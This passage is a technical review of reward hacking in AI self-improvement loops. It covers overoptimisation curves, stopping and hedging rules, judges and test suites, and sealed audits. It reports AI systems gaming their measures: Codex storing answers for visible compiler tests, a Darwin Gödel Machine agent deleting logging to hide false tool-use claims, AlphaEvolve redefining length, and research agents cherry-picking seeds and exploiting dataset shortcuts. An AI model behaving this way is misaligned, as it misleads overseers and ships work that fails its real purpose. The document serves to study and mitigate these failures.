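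The theorem explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. The proxy in its proof is an unbiased estimate given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. That reward can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong. Aouad and colleagues didn't refit the 2022 curves, train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human judgements, so their results are only partial evidence that the rise and fall has the same form in current models.

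### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the peak with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, as in Skalse and colleagues' proof, so the true reward and the proxy each rise fastest in one direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls, because frequencies can't be negative and the environment limits which situations a policy can reach.

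An analogy is a walker who wants to go north but follows a compass that points 40 degrees too far east. Her progress in the compass direction is the proxy, and her progress north is the true reward. In an open field, each step she takes in the compass direction moves her 0.77 of a step north. Then she meets a wall that runs 10 degrees south of east. Each step along the wall moves her half a step in the compass direction but also 0.17 of a step south, so the proxy keeps rising, more slowly than before, while the true reward falls.

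If she knows that the compass is wrong by at most θ degrees, she can protect herself. When her path makes an angle φ with the compass direction, true north could be as much as φ + θ away from her path. If that sum is more than 90 degrees, she may be losing ground. This happens when cos φ < sin θ, and cos φ is her progress by the compass per step. The stopping rule is therefore to stop at the first policy from which the next step would satisfy

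(rise in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < s × sin θ,

where s is the fastest rate at which the proxy could rise with no walls in the way. For the walker, s is 1 and sin 40° is 0.64. The wall allows a rate of only 0.5, so she stops when she reaches it. A patience rule would have let her continue, because the proxy was still rising.

The rule depends on a correct limit for the proxy's error. If she believed her compass was off by at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34, and she would slide along the wall and lose progress. If she assumed 60 degrees, she would be safe but might stop too soon in another room. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from how the proxy was trained, or from direct measurements of the true reward, such as expert judgements.

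The researchers tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids and branching trees, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, even though the researchers approximated the path it assumes. It also reduced the reward by 10–44% on average, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within θ of the proxy could decline, even if the actual one would have kept rising. That is a large loss when most runs would have had no fall, and the researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

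The coding agent's owner couldn't apply the formula directly, because nobody can list every situation the agent might meet. A rough version may still be useful. If large changes in the agent's behaviour now bring only small gains in P, the loop has probably run out of changes that improve both P and J, and the next accepted change deserves a closer look.

### Relying less on the top score

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how far to trust a reward model, the proxy, when it is used to choose among several answers from a fixed model. Best-of-n always takes the answer with the highest proxy score, so it is the most exposed to errors in the highest scores.

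They rank answers by their percentile u on the proxy's scale, from 0 to 1. If r(u) is the average true reward at that percentile, the expected true reward of best-of-n is the integral

∫ r(u) × n u^(n−1) du, from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight moves towards u = 1. Suppose r(u) = u − u¹⁰, so true reward rises over most of the scale and drops sharply near the top. The integral is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10), which is 0.41 for a single answer, 0.52 for the best of three and 0.08 for the best of a hundred. The best choice of n is three, and answers at the 75th percentile have a higher true reward than those at the 50th.

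Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, the expected true reward can change direction at most once as pressure on the proxy increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but only one of the four patterns rises to a peak and then falls. The theorem rules out curves with several peaks, which makes the best setting much easier to find. A self-improvement loop doesn't have this guarantee, because each round changes what the proposer will try next.

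One way to hedge is to choose among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the proxy has no influence, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best λ, or the best n, from a set of answers that have both proxy and true scores.

In one test, the researchers altered a proxy so that it ranked only the top 5% of 60,000 answers in the wrong order. With about 50 or more samples, a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also tried proxies trained on simulated preferences, some with a quarter of the labels reversed. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning λ kept it at the peak. Where the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

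The coding agent's owner could hedge in a similar way by choosing at random among the candidates with good scores. But if an exploit were available to many candidates, the owner would still often select one that used it, and without some true scores the owner wouldn't know how much randomness to add.

### Retraining the proxy between rounds

Stopping and hedging leave the proxy unchanged, but developers who train models on human feedback often collect new judgements on the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. This should help with extremal Goodhart, because the new proxy is trained on the kinds of answers that the optimised policy now gives.

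Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked out what their curve would predict. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining for k rounds adds b × d × log k to the reward. This moves the peak k times further out and makes it k times higher, so four rounds would quadruple the maximum gain.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds and found a much smaller benefit. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 and 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed with each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. True reward fell below zero for the first round's policies once their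 KL divergence passed about 200, but stayed positive at that distance in later rounds.

The results depended heavily on what the researchers carried over from one round to the next. Proxies trained on the judgements from all rounds performed best. Those trained on only the latest judgements, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, did worse. With the smaller proxies, averaging several reward models was no better than using the newest one.

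It was also safest to restart from the original policy each time. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the damage carried over. In one series, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even with new reward models. The prediction of a fourfold gain assumes that distance from the original policy adds up in this way from round to round. In practice, policies that started a round far from the original had also become less varied and had trouble improving.

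For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to add tests for the faults found in recent versions, keep all the old tests, and restart from an early harness instead of repairing one full of exploits. Wolf and colleagues tested only small language models, so this is a reasonable guess, not an established method. Someone would also have to find the faults first.

### Locating the peak

A loop that measures only its proxy can't detect when true performance has peaked. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, while performance by human standards improves only for an initial period. In the 2022 experiments, proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d and did not indicate when true reward began to fall.

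An owner cannot tell from proxy scores alone when J peaks. If two loops produce identical proxy scores for 40 rounds, J could still peak at round 10 in one and round 30 in the other. Any rule that uses only those scores will stop both loops at the same round, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. The remedies above avoid this problem only by using other information. Karwowski's rule requires a limit on the proxy's error, HedgeTune requires true scores for a sample of answers, and fitting a and b requires true rewards at several distances.

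The owner therefore has to measure J now and then, for example by having engineers review the agent's work on real user requests. These measurements can be rough because the curve is nearly flat at the top. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, stopping anywhere between d = 1.5 and d = 2.5 keeps at least about 94% of the maximum gain, while stopping at d = 3 keeps 75%.

Measuring J even roughly takes work. If engineers review two versions on the same 100 requests and judge them differently on 20, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. With a review of that size, they would probably detect a 10-point fall in J but usually miss a 3-point fall. To reduce the standard error to 1.5 points, they would have to review about 900 requests for each version.

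## Gaming in loops scored by model judges and by tests

The overoptimisation curves came from experiments that used a reward model in place of people. Most self-improvement loops instead get their scores from a language model judge or an automatic test suite, and researchers have measured how loops game both.

### A judge that has followed the conversation

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of gaming with a model judge in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a language model, the judge, rated each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and gave written advice. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. After five rewrites, human annotators with a background in the humanities rated every version by the same rubric. Three people rated each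 version, and nobody rated two versions from the same series.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar ratings, but the judge rated the rewrites much higher than the annotators did. The judge's ratings levelled off near the top, while the annotators' ratings stalled and then fell at the last rewrite. Both sets of ratings kept rising only for grammar. On the other items, the annotators' ratings either stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell over the last few.

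GPT-4 also rated its own rewrites too highly, but the human ratings were rising by the end, so the two measures didn't move in opposite directions.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model. If the model mistakes ornate wording for vivid detail, the author will add ornate wording, the judge will reward it, and the text will become more ornate with each rewrite.

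The researchers also had a third copy of GPT-3.5 rate each essay without seeing the conversation or the earlier versions. Its ratings stayed close to the human ones, although it had the same blind spots as the other two copies. Shared blind spots therefore can't fully explain the judge's inflated ratings, and something in the conversation must also have raised them.

Pan and colleagues let each role see either one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the judge and the annotators was statistically significant only when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. The researchers think that as the shared history grows, the instructions that distinguish the two copies matter less, and both come to misread the rubric in the same way.

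This part of the evidence is weaker because each combination had only 23 series of essays, and a gap that is significant in one setting but not in another may be about the same size in both. It is also odd that a judge with three rounds of history and an author with one did better than a pair with one round each, since the first pair shared at least as much history.

One precaution, based on the third copy, is to have the judge rate each version in a fresh conversation, which takes one extra call per round. But the third copy's ratings never influenced the rewriting in this experiment. If they had, the author would have been optimising against them, and they might have become inflated too.

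### Newer models as critics of their own work

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and the difference between them suggests that the essay result may be milder in current models. Tests from 2026 are less direct, but they give little reason to trust a model's assessment of its own progress. In Park and Choi's experiment, for example, the stronger model that judged edits accepted many useless ones.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study in which a model reviewed its own search for signs of gaming. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of a neural network on a graphics processor. During the search, the loop measured only how fast each kernel ran by itself. Afterwards, the researchers measured the speed of full training runs that used the kernel. They counted a case as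 reward hacking if the kernel was faster by itself but training was no faster, or failed.

The loops also ran on ten algorithm-design problems from programming contests. On these problems, a run counted as hacking if its score improved on a limited set of visible test cases but not on the full hidden set.

In some versions of the loop, the model paused at certain points to read the history of edits and scores and check whether the search was exploiting the measurement. If it found a problem, the loop added a warning to later prompts. The table gives the share of runs that ended in hacking.

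| When the model reviewed its search | Kernels | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing the search after each new best score worked best on the kernels and worst on the contest problems. Reviews after 15% of steps helped, but those after 10% and 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for this difference, so the improvement may not recur. One likely weakness is that the reviews changed only the refinement signal. The loop still selected candidates by their visible score, so a hack that the model had noticed could still be selected.

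*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. One proposed rewrite made the agent choose among its solutions by asking a model judge to compare them in pairs. The rewritten agent scored 0.090 lower on hidden data than the version it would have replaced. The seven rewrites that AIDE² accepted in its main run added 0.075 in total. This was only one rejected proposal, so a better-designed comparison might have done well.

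### Visible tests and held-out tests

A test suite's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the work looks, but the suite checks only the cases it contains. SpecBench measures how much this limitation matters when an agent builds a whole program. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

The agent receives a written specification, starter code and a set of visible tests. It writes a program, runs the tests and revises the program until its budget runs out. The researchers then run held-out tests, which the agent has never seen. The visible tests each check one feature, while the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while one held-out query does all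 three. The reference solution to each task passes both sets.

The measure of gaming is

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The held-out tests in SpecBench, unlike the fresh tasks in the statistical gates, check the same program more realistically, so Δ can show a systematic difference between the score and the goal.

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all the runs passed almost every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely. Models that scored lower on a general-knowledge exam had larger gaps between visible and held-out scores, but stronger models had large gaps too. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on how the loop searched.

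In the most extreme case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler and produced a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the loop discarded it because the program with stored answers scored higher on the selection signal.

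Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table.

### What the gap counts

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, but an unfinished program will usually have one even if the agent didn't cheat, because combinations of features are harder to get right than single features. Codex's genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points. The gap is better understood as the amount by which the visible score overstates the program's quality, whatever the cause. A gate that selects on the visible score can choose the wrong version whether or not the agent cheated. If the agent stores answers, it needs a test it can't anticipate, but if it can't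 design a coherent database, it needs more skill.

Another C compiler shows how a gap can arise without any attempt to game these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and the compiler's developers checked it against a public suite of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The public suite contains only valid programs, so nothing had pushed the developers or the model to handle invalid ones.

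The 14.5-point gap probably understates the problem. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the public suite that guided the compiler's development, and the compiler passes that whole suite. Its roughly 50 failures must therefore all be among the other 149 tests, so it fails about a third of those.

The researchers also tried adding combined tests to the visible set. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. The gap barely changed on several other tasks, and on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, which the researchers attribute to conflicting demands on closely connected code. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that can do the task but lacks feedback.

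The gap between the visible and held-out scores can shrink because the visible score falls, even if the program hasn't improved. An owner who adds harder visible tests should therefore track the held-out score as well as the gap.

### Longer programs and longer searches

The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of Δ, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. They put the worst-case gap at 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. A 100-point gap means that a program passed every visible test and no held-out test.

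They attribute this to the number of ways parts of a program can interact. A program with 20 features has 190 pairs of features, and one with 40 has 780, so tests of single features cover a smaller share of what can go wrong as programs grow. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in their fit, since some short programs have difficult interactions and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

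The benchmark's design may account for some of the trend. The shortest and longest tasks have nearly the same number of visible tests on average (53 and 54), but the longest reference solutions are about nine times the size. The short tasks therefore have roughly ten visible tests per thousand lines, and the long tasks have roughly one. The benchmark can't separate the effect of task length from the effect of having fewer tests per line, so an owner whose test suite grew along with the program might see a smaller effect.

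More search didn't reliably close the gap either. In SpecBench, the typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew in later steps. The gap grew more steeply in the kernel study, where the share of kernels that ran faster by themselves exceeded the share that sped up training by 26.4 points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100. Most of the real gains seem to have come in early steps, while later steps mainly produced kernels that ran faster by themselves but didn't speed up training.

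Some of these kernels may have been real speedups. If a kernel takes up 1% of training time and becomes twice as fast, training speeds up by only 0.5%. With timing noise of 1%, the measurement would show no gain about 31% of the time, and the researchers would count the kernel as hacked. Such errors could inflate the study's measured level of hacking, though they're less likely to explain why the difference doubled.

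### Evaluators that rely on the candidate

Stopping an agent from editing its evaluator, as the Hyperagents experiments did, doesn't protect the evidence that the evaluator uses. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports an example. The agent sometimes claimed to have used tools that it had never run, so the researchers set the system to fix this fault, using a check that looked for false claims in the agent's logs. The agent's own code wrote those logs, so it could game the check without editing it. One version earned a perfect score by removing the part of the logging that the check depended on, which hid the fault without fixing it.

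Users of AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs, had similar problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Each experiment had an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve couldn't modify, but it could choose what its programs passed to that function. One user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Another found that a program had returned a custom list type that redefined length.

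Before each experiment, a model reviewed the set-up for known weaknesses. The researchers considered this useful for catching common problems early, but new hacks still appeared regularly during the searches. Users learned to begin with a short run, see how AlphaEvolve exploited the score, close the loophole and start again. They rarely read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines, and instead looked at the mathematical object a program had built, often as a picture, to judge whether the progress was real.

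Closing a loophole could conflict with guiding the search. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to cover a set of points with as few planes as possible. Most changes left the number of planes the same, so the score did not guide the search. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed partial credit for covering almost all the points. The user warned that covering 99% is a very different problem from covering 100%. They discussed a heavy penalty for missing points, which would still let the search pass through incomplete answers.

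Using separate signals could also resolve this conflict. The proposer could read the partial credit while the gate counts only complete solutions. At least one user asked for something similar, the best score among results with no violations.

Bäuerle and colleagues relied on interviews, messages and usage logs, and they don't give a rate of hacking. Their study is good evidence that experts often encounter these hacks and have to work to remove them, but it can't show whether AlphaEvolve produces more of them than other systems do, or whether they become more common the longer a search runs.

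### Lucky seeds and shortcuts in the data

Held-out data can catch an agent that has memorised its tests, but it doesn't catch everything. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem: how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

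where "teacher" is the accuracy of the weak model, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained from it, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels. The agents never saw the labels. They sent predictions to a server, which returned the PGR on held-out test data.

The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work on judging chat responses. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods. But the agents also gamed the score in two ways that need different remedies.

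One was the habit Akhbari describes of trying many random seeds in private and sharing only the best result. This makes the result hard to correct because it hides the number of attempts. Suppose nine agents have equally good methods, the noise across seeds has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each agent shares the best of ten runs. The top result on their forum will be about 2.5 points too high. A reader who sees nine results and corrects for picking the best of nine would subtract only 1.5 points.

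Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed such hacks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. Gains from luck do disappear, though, when someone repeats the method with new seeds on new data.

The other kind of gaming exploited shortcuts in the datasets, which repetition doesn't expose. In the mathematics data, the task was to judge whether a proposed answer was right. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it then ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In the coding data, an agent found that it could learn which programs were correct by running them against some tests.

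Suppose the teacher is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90%, and choosing the most common answer is right 84% of the time. The PGR is then 0.8. If the owner randomly splits the problems into two halves and tests the method on the half the agent never used, the PGR will again be about 0.8, because the rule contains no information about any particular problem. A random split can expose reliance on details of individual examples, but not on a pattern that runs through the whole dataset, because both halves contain that pattern. In the two-part gap, P − P̄ is close to zero and almost all of the error is in P̄ − J.

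The real purpose is to supervise a model on questions that people can't answer. The shortcut is useless for this because a supervisor with a single answer to a new question has no other answers to count.

The researchers had tried to remove such patterns in advance. They balanced correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone didn't indicate whether a program was correct. They also took programs from several language models, so that no single model's style would dominate, but this created a new clue. An agent learned to group the programs by the model that had probably written them, and some groups contained more correct programs than others.

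Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. The researchers ran the main search on the chat data, where they considered shortcuts harder to find. They held out mathematics and coding to test whether the methods transferred. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. They suspect that their way of extracting the larger model's preferences was too simple.

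These tests are stricter than a split because they change the dataset or the model, and a shortcut that depends on either may stop working. In a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents developed training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The strongest methods also reduced misbehaviour on a separate benchmark, in audits that used longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. An audit measures behaviour differently from the original benchmark, so gains that come from a quirk of that benchmark are unlikely to carry over.

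### A lineage in which gaming declined

Reward hacking doesn't always increase as a loop continues. In the main AIDE² experiment, it fell along a lineage of agents that the loop selected only by grade.

AIDE² has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits one final solution per task. The agent's grade is the average score of these final solutions on hidden data. The outer loop rewrites the agent's code and keeps the new version only if its grade beats the best so far. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

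Srikanth and colleagues then tested three agents from this line on GPU kernels, which had played no part in selecting the agents. They added a production agent that their company, Weco AI, had developed by hand over two years. Each agent had 20 steps to speed up a kernel in isolation, and the researchers then put the result into a training run for one of three kinds of model. This gave 38 pairs of a kernel and a training run, with results averaged over three seeds. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation and then either lost more than half of that speedup in training or crashed. The last column converts the published percentages into counts.

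| Agent | Reward hacking | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Version 85, the last accepted | 32% | 12 |
| Agent developed by hand | 39% | 15 |

If the pairs were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be about two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Version 85 and the hand-developed agent differ by only three pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

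A kernel that never gets faster in isolation can't count as hacked, so an agent that achieved nothing would have a hacking rate of 0%. The rates alone therefore don't show whether the later agents produced more kernels that really speed up training or just fewer that appeared to be fast. The second explanation is less likely because version 85 also beat the original agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set, so it had become a better optimiser in general.

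The researchers describe the decline as something the loop never explicitly optimised for. That is true of kernels, but gaming would still have lowered an agent's grade, because an agent that exploited the public scores would have submitted solutions that did badly on the hidden data. About a quarter of the rewrites that were graded and rejected had a higher public score than the incumbent, so a gate that used public scores would have accepted them.

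Srikanth and colleagues point to changes in version 85 that may have contributed to the decline. Every prompt for writing code included a reminder that hidden data would determine the score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. This may be the simplest explanation, and adding the same reminder to the original agent would test it. Another change penalised solutions that scored suspiciously far above their rivals. The researchers replayed the saved runs and found that this penalty had never changed the choice of solution, so it can't explain the decline in those runs. They say they don't know which rewrites were responsible.

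On one task, the hidden scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed. Version 85 included a patch that prevented this, and the researchers note that AIDE² repaired the evaluation when it could have exploited it. The repair was reasonable, but it deserves a more cautious reading than the researchers give it, because it probably also raised the grade. It also means that code written by the loop could affect how the hidden scoring ran, which is the same kind of access that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to defeat its check.

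The decline is compatible with the earlier finding that gaming grew between step 10 and step 100. That search revised one kernel and selected on its visible speed, so more steps gave it more chances to exploit the visible score. The rounds in AIDE² revised the agent that carries out such searches and selected on hidden results, and repeating this selection seems to have favoured agents that exploited visible scores less.

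These results may not generalize, because the rates come from one line of agents, one inner model (Gemini 3 Flash) and one family of tasks, and the company that built the system also tested it. The kernel test allowed only 20 steps, so it doesn't show whether version 85 would still hack less after 100 steps. Even the best agent gamed nearly a third of the pairs. The most informative experiment would repeat the outer loop, grading agents on public scores, to see whether hacking rises across versions instead.

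## Checks that the loop cannot see

To check whether a loop still serves its purpose, its owner needs a measurement that the loop hasn't been optimising, such as a sealed test. Before the run, the owner sets aside tasks that neither the proposer nor the gate will use and stores them, with their answers, outside the agent's reach. A separate program runs chosen versions on these tasks and withholds the scores until the loop ends. Since the scores can't have influenced any version, they have no selection bias.

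### How a sealed test wears out

A test becomes less independent whenever its results affect a later decision, even if no agent sees the tasks. Suppose the coding agent's owner runs the loop ten times, scores each run's version on a sealed test of 200 tasks and ships the one with the best score. The winner's curse inflates that score, just as it does when a gate picks the best of several candidates. Using the failures to rewrite the proposer's instructions would make the test even less independent.

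Scale Labs, which publishes the data company Scale AI's benchmarks, has a rule against this. It lists a model only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts.

New tasks restore the check's independence. *CogRSI* (2026) describes a loop that improves how a system reasons about what people in stories know and believe. The loop keeps a change only if the average gain over several fresh groups of trials exceeds a set margin. The researchers also drew a confirmatory sample of 2,470 questions after making every design decision, so the sample couldn't have influenced any of them. Tasks are easy to refresh when a program can write them, as in *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), which generates them from templates at a chosen level of difficulty.

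A fresh batch of tasks may be easier than the last one, so the old and new versions of the agent should both attempt it. Fresh tasks made from an old template also share that template's weaknesses. CogRSI's development data all come from one story generator, and its main test adds questions from seven other benchmarks.

Hidden tests must also be protected from the agent. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Scale AI caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. Blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for self-improving agents, forbids its agent to look for test questions or evaluator files and has a separate program control the formal evaluation. The agent can still end the run by reporting that it has found no further justified improvement.

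### Checks that the agent writes itself

Many loops have no outside check because the agent writes its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could revise both its program and the tests used to evaluate it. The researchers measured the program's real performance in hidden games with slightly different dynamics, such as actions that sometimes repeated.

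All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 of them played worse than a random player. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that lost by the maximum of 21 points. A random player loses by 20.7, so these six programs just had no skill, which is still a serious failure given their high self-scores. In one Breakout run, the real score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

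Stricter rules for the tests didn't solve the problem. One rule stopped models from weakening their tests, and another required each program to beat a trivial program. Under either rule, four of six models did worse than with no rule. A program can satisfy both rules and still be worse than the version it replaces.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. If α is the chance of rejecting a sound change and β the chance of accepting a harmful one, then

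α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV measures, from 0 to 1, how differently the evidence is distributed for sound and harmful changes. If TV is 0.2, a gate that rejects only 10% of sound changes must accept at least 70% of harmful ones. The result doesn't show that self-written tests always have a low TV, and an outside check helps only if it raises TV.

Their remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, which shares the acronym SEAL with the unrelated system that trains on its own material. The agent keeps its tests for debugging, but a hidden audit compares the candidate with the incumbent. The gate accepts the candidate if

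c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|),

where c and b are the audit scores of the candidate and the incumbent, and δ and ρ set how much of a drop it will tolerate. Otherwise it restores the incumbent and its tests. The agent learns only the decision. Because the gate always compares with the latest incumbent, small losses can build up. With a tolerance of 5%, ten accepted losses could remove 40% of the score. Comparing each candidate with the best saved version as well would prevent this.

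In the main Breakout experiment, the audit raised the final score for all six models, but the conditions allowed different numbers of proposals. A smaller experiment with four models allowed the same number in each condition. The table gives averages across the models.

| Gate | Final score | Loss from the peak | Changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Agent's own tests, keeping the incumbent after a failure | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
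| Hidden audit, keeping the incumbent after a failure | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

Most of the benefit came from being able to reject changes. The agent's own tests provided 6.2 of the 7.7 points gained, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that an outside check is necessary. In the main experiment, however, the gate that used those tests did worse than no gate for three of the five models that finished. The value of the outside evidence remains uncertain.

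Showing the agent its audit scores never helped on average. One model's final score averaged 12.7 when it saw the audit scores and 35.1 when it didn't. This is only weak evidence for hiding them, because each average covers three runs and the runs averaging 35.1 had a half-range of 26.

The audit also made at least one clear mistake, accepting a program whose audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

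Agents can also favour a lenient reviewer even when they don't write the test. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that had several automatic reviewers for their two research papers. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer and cited it in their final reports, but human experts rejected both papers.

### A theorem about sealed audits

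Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, make a stronger claim for outside checks. They consider a model that learns to predict data and receives a reward in each round equal to the fall in its error on a fixed audit:

r₍t₎ = E(h₍t−1₎) − E(h₍t₎),

where E(h) is the average error of version h over the whole population of audit examples. When we add up the rewards, every intermediate term cancels:

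r₁ + r₂ + … + r₍T₎ = E(h₀) − E(h₍T₎).

The total reward therefore equals the agent's net improvement from start to finish. An agent can't collect extra reward by forgetting something and learning it again, because it loses as much reward by forgetting as it gains by relearning.

A real audit has a finite number of examples, so its measured error can differ from the true error. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any version the loop could reach. The measured error can be wrong by at most Δ at the start and Δ at the end, so the total reward overstates the improvement by at most 2Δ, however many rounds the loop runs.

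The proof is short, and the hard part is bounding Δ. For a list of versions fixed in advance, Mittal and Gupta bound it with the same kind of formula that allowed an error of up to 14 points for 200 tasks and 100 candidates. With those numbers, the theorem allows the gain to be overstated by up to 29 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 18,000 tasks. An agent that can rewrite its code freely can reach far more than 100 versions.

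If the reward ignores losses, a model can appear to improve by going back and forth between two states. In one experiment, a model collected 1.42 units of reward this way while its true performance changed by −0.07. A log that adds up accepted gains but leaves out later losses has the same fault. In another experiment, a model selected the data used to score it, and its reward was about 40 times its improvement on the fixed audit. When a model trained directly on an audit of 24 examples, its score improved by 2.39 while its true performance worsened by 1.50.

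In another simulation, an attacker could query a 200-example audit 8,000 times and saw only the scores. It overstated its improvement by 3.24, about twice the limit of 1.64. The formula for that limit assumes 8,000 versions fixed in advance, so it did not apply to this attacker, which chose its versions after seeing earlier scores. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the overstatement to 1.37, which is below the limit but still large. The Ladder, rounding the scores, and reporting only one score at the end each reduced it to zero.

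Using the audit reward to choose training data helped only slightly. A model trained this way reached 38.7% accuracy on grid puzzles, compared with 37.6% for one trained on evenly chosen data.

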